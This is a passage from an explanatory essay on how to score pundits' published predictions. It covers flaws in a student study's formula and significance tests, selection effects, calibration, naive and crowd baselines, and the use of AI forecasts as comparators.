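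The formula also ignores base rates, meaning how often events of that kind happen anyway. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, got 11 of 13 predictions right and scored 6.9, which the students attributed largely to his being on the winning side. The columnist Cal Thomas, who predicted a Republican president, scored −8.7. When the students compared accuracy with 30 characteristics of the predictions and the people who made them, political leaning had the largest effect, and liberals did better. Because the data cover only one election, which Democrats won, nobody can tell whether the liberals forecast well or just predicted the result they wanted.

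Finally, the score rewards easy predictions. Hank Paulson's predictions during the financial crisis included "We will work through this", and Maureen Dowd predicted that a huge number of troops would be in Iraq "for a long time". The students acknowledged that several of their best performers had made obvious predictions. George Will scored 0.8 with 18 right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged. If he had added twenty predictions as safe as Paulson's, he would have scored 3.5 without knowing anything more about politics.

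### Correcting the significance test

The students also tested whether each commentator was better than a coin flip. The usual way is to calculate the probability that a coin would do at least as well. David Brooks got 13 of 19 right. There are 524,288 possible sequences of 19 tosses, and 43,796 of them have 13 or more heads, so the probability is 0.084.

The students counted only the sequences with exactly 13 heads. There are 27,132 of those, which gives a probability of 0.052. They called this method "more conservative" than the usual one, although they knew that the usual one produces larger figures and makes fewer commentators look better than a coin. Their method is less conservative, because a conservative test is harder to pass.

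Their method goes badly wrong in large samples because every exact result is improbable. The probability of getting exactly 500 heads in 1,000 coin tosses is only about 0.025, so by the students' usual threshold of 0.05, a commentator who got exactly half of 1,000 predictions right would differ significantly from a coin.

The table gives the students' figures beside the corrected ones. The last column is a 95% interval for each person's underlying hit rate, using Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. Hedges count as misses throughout, as in the students' test.

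| Commentator | Correct | Students' figure | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 of 17 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 66% to 97% |
| Maureen Dowd | 9 of 11 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 52% to 95% |
| David Brooks | 13 of 19 | 0.052 | 0.084 | 46% to 85% |
| Kathleen Parker | 4 of 6 | 0.234 | 0.344 | 30% to 90% |
| George Will | 18 of 48 | 0.026 (worse) | 0.056 (worse) | 25% to 52% |

The correction matters most for Will, whom the students marked as significantly worse than a coin. His corrected p-value is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. If the test leaves out his hedges, he is not close to significantly worse, because he was right on 18 of the 32 predictions in which he took a side. The students gave Sam Donaldson of ABC the same mark for getting 7 right out of 25, but nine of those were hedges. A coin would get 7 or fewer right out of 16 about 40% of the time. Both men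 got the mark because they hedged so often.

The students' abstract lists Parker among the people who did better than a coin flip, but she got four out of six predictions right, and flipping a coin would do at least that well about a third of the time.

The students tested 26 people, so one or two would probably pass at the 0.05 level even if everyone were guessing. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0019. Only Krugman's corrected figure is low enough to show that he did better than chance.

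Even he may not have been better than an ordinary well-informed person. If such a person had a three-in-four chance of getting each of his predictions right, the chance of getting at least 15 of the 17 right would be about 0.16. Comparing a commentator with a coin toss is a weak test when he chooses his own subjects, because he can choose ones that are easy to predict.

The intervals assume that predictions are independent, so they are also too narrow for anyone who repeats a prediction. Lindsey Graham's many predictions of a McCain victory were plainly not independent. Ranking people takes far more data than the students had. A scorer needs about 350 independent predictions from each of two commentators to have an 80% chance of detecting that one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%.

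### What authors choose to publish

More data won't help if authors publish an unusual selection of their forecasts. Lehner and colleagues found that the intelligence and political documents they scored left out obvious forecasts, because the documents were short and dealt with perplexing subjects. Authors also wrote mostly about events they expected, and sometimes phrased an unlikely event as something that would not happen.

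These habits can make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose a perfectly calibrated analyst forecasts 100 events but publishes only the ten she considers 75% likely. Her average Brier score will be about 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or 0.19. If she had also published the other ninety forecasts, all at either 5% or 95%, her average would be about 0.06. Her published score is three times worse because she left out forecasts her readers would have found obvious.

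Lehner and colleagues make the same point using the mean absolute error, the average gap between the probability and the outcome. The analyst's published forecasts would have an expected error of about 0.37. The researchers' fourteen documents had an error of 0.356, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. A well-calibrated author who published only forecasts of this kind would therefore get about the same error as the documents, poor as it looks.

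Discrimination is even more sensitive to the choice of events, and wording alone can change it. Suppose an author publishes eight forecasts at 75%, and six come true. The average probability is 75% both for events that happened and for events that didn't, so the forecasts show no discrimination. Now suppose an editor rewrites four of them, three that came true and one that didn't, as their opposites, so that "the government will survive" at 75% becomes "the government will fall" at 25%. The average becomes 62.5% for events that happened and 37.5% for events that didn't. The rewording makes the author appear better at telling them apart but leaves the Brier score unchanged.

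Lehner and colleagues therefore relied on calibration, which they found to be similar in three quite different studies. On an index where 0 is perfect, their documents scored 0.018, Tetlock's experts scored 0.025, and Mandel's intelligence analysts, who had supplied their own numbers, scored 0.014. On an index of discrimination, where higher is better, Mandel's analysts scored 0.58 and the documents 0.24.

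The argument holds if authors choose what to publish by how likely it seems, but it is weaker if they choose by how dramatic it is. A columnist may have sound opinions on most subjects but write mainly about the few that excite her too much, so that her published forecasts are overconfident even if her private ones aren't. Lehner and colleagues studied professional analysts, who may be less prone to this than columnists.

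A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Somebody who calls three near-certainties and one near-impossibility "likely" will be right three times out of four, so a scorer who reads "likely" as 75% will find her perfectly calibrated. Luck also matters in small samples. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 75% will get six or fewer right about 22% of the time and look overconfident. Calibration is the most informative of these measures for a set of published forecasts, but a scorer who reports it should show the number of forecasts at each probability.

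### Naive baselines

Comparing a commentator with another forecaster on the same events removes much of the selection problem. If she writes only about hard subjects, the other forecaster has to forecast them too.

The simplest comparison is with a naive baseline, a rule that requires no insight. In FRED's table, US inflation averaged 2.3%, 1.8% and 1.4% a year in the three five-year periods before Summers's essay. It was below 2% in two of the three, so a naive forecaster would have put the chance of inflation below 2% at 67%. At five years, that forecast scores 0.11, worse than the superforecasters and much worse than Summers at 85%.

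The naive forecaster scores best at ten years. Inflation averaged 2.03% from October 2000 to October 2010 and 1.6% from October 2005 to October 2015. Only the first average is above 2%, so the rule gives 50% and scores 0.25, against 0.52 for the superforecasters and at least 0.49 for Summers. Two overlapping periods are very little evidence, and the better score was mostly luck, but the comparison shows how confident the others were that inflation would be low.

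Sports offers better baselines because bookmakers set odds on every game. Fantasy Nerds' *2025 NFL Picks Accuracy Leaderboard* ranks American football pundits and bookmakers together. Regan Holgate, of the Cincinnati television station WXIX, came first with 141 correct picks, and the bookmaker FanDuel tied for third with 138. If Holgate and FanDuel picked the same games and disagreed on 31 of them, she was right on 17 of those and FanDuel on 14. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 17 of 31 right more than a third of the time. Holgate's rank also probably reflects some luck, as the top rank on a long list of pundits usually does.

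### Credit for boldness

Few political claims have odds attached, but PunditTracker tried to supply something similar. It followed 120 well-known American pundits in politics, finance and sports. KUOW's *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits*, an interview with co-founder Sanjay Ayer, describes the aim as bringing accountability to predictions on television, on radio and in newspapers. According to *Pundits better confident that the truth*, the site graded pundits on how many of their predictions came true, and also gave credit for correct predictions that had seemed unlikely, judged by the odds a betting shop might offer.

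Scott Alexander suggests a similar test on Astral Codex Ten, treating each claim as a purchase on a prediction market and seeing how the portfolio performs. Suppose one pundit makes ten calls that the market puts at 80%, and eight come true. If she bets $1 on each, every correct call pays $1.25, so she gets back exactly the $10 she staked. Another pundit makes ten calls that the market puts at 20%, and three come true. With the same $1 bets, each correct call pays $5, so he gets back $15. He has beaten the market and she has only matched it, even though she was right more often.

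This corrects the bias toward easy calls, but luck now has a larger effect. If the market priced all his long shots correctly, he would still get three or more out of ten right about 32% of the time. With one hit he would lose half his money. A betting score also doesn't measure the value Alexander sees in people who are often very wrong but occasionally right when nobody else is. He thinks they are worth having, even if they lose money, because they introduce important ideas.

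A forecast can also be bold because of the probability it assigns. If a columnist gives a coup a 10% chance when everyone else says 1%, her forecast is bold even though she doesn't expect a coup. If a scorer records it as a prediction of no coup, she gets little credit when one happens, although she gave it ten times the probability that everyone else did. Comparing her Brier score with the crowd's would show the difference.

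### Crowds, AI forecasts and common questions

Comparing a forecaster's score with a crowd's can show whether a bad score came from poor forecasting or a hard question. In his list for 2021, Matt Yglesias gave a 70% chance each to a Supreme Court vacancy, diplomatic relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and President Biden ending the year with more approval than disapproval. None of these happened, so he scores 0.49 on each.

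| Event | Yglesias | Metaculus forecast | Metaculus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's approval above disapproval | 0.49 | 83% | 0.69 |
| Supreme Court vacancy | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Israel and Saudi Arabia | 0.49 | 38% | 0.14 |

He got the same score on all three forecasts, but he beat the crowd on Biden and lost to it on the other two. Unlike the Metaculus forecasts, the crowd's forecast should come from the day the commentator published, and ideally from people who haven't read her.

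Most columns don't have a crowd forecasting the same events, so a scorer could ask an AI system to forecast them instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best systems have probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, but the 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so the margin could easily have been chance.

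*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, argues that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices, and that the benchmark's questions are easier than the sparse-data problems Good Judgment's clients bring. *The copier line* found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown. Copying the market matters less for scoring commentary than for ranking AI systems, because the scorer can use the market price directly where one exists. AI forecasts are most useful where there is no market, but there is less evidence of their accuracy in those cases.

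The AI forecast also has to be made when the claim is published. If a model is asked today about Summers's 2015 claim, its training data probably includes what inflation did afterwards. A scorer collecting new claims should record the AI forecast on the day of publication, with the model's name and the exact proposition. For old claims, a naive rule that uses only data from before the claim is safer.

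Lehner and colleagues recommend common questions for comparing sources. The scorer writes well-defined propositions, and readers infer the probability each document implies for each one. Error and discrimination then become meaningful because every source is scored on the same events. This would suit a comparison of several investment banks' annual outlooks, which address many of the same topics.

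Columnists' predictions overlap less. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says that he has no business forecasting Apple's computer chips and that part of being a good pundit is staying within one's expertise. Scoring every columnist on the same questions would penalize him for gaps he never hid. He also doubts that a list of predictions represents a pundit's work. For example, Yglesias wrote a column arguing that figures for people's wealth are a poor guide to who is needy, and his success in predicting a Supreme Court vacancy hardly bears on whether that argument is sound. Alexander's answer is to put predictions at the end of the posts that imply them. A scorer can similarly compare each columnist with the crowd on the columnist's own claims, publish the average difference, and rank two columnists directly only on subjects they share.

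### Publishing every defensible reading

A record of twenty claims could have thousands of combinations of readings, so each rule for choosing a reading should apply to the whole record. For deadlines, the scorer can use either the shortest or the longest period that each author's text supports. For hedged words, the scorer can use the bottom, middle or top of the panel's range. Combining these rules gives six scores. The numbers in this table are invented.

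| Reading of the hedged words | Shortest deadlines | Longest deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Top | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Crowd, on the same propositions | 0.20 | 0.20 |

This columnist beats the crowd in two of the six cases, both with short deadlines. Readers can fairly call her good if they think she was writing about the next year or two, but not if they think she meant the next decade. The crowd has to forecast the short and long versions separately, because its ten-year probability can't be inferred from its one-year probability.

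A reading is defensible only if something the author wrote at the time supports it. For example, Summers's figure for the years after 2020 rules out treating the claim as a forecast for the next month. The scorer should quote the supporting words beside each reading, so that a critic can challenge one reading without rejecting the whole record.

An editor will usually want a single number for the headline, so the scorer can choose a main scoring rule before looking up any outcomes and print the other rules' scores next to the main one. The headline should describe the comparison with the crowd as undecided if different rules produce different winners, or if the lead is small relative to the interval around it. The lead would be that small for nearly everyone in the Hamilton study.
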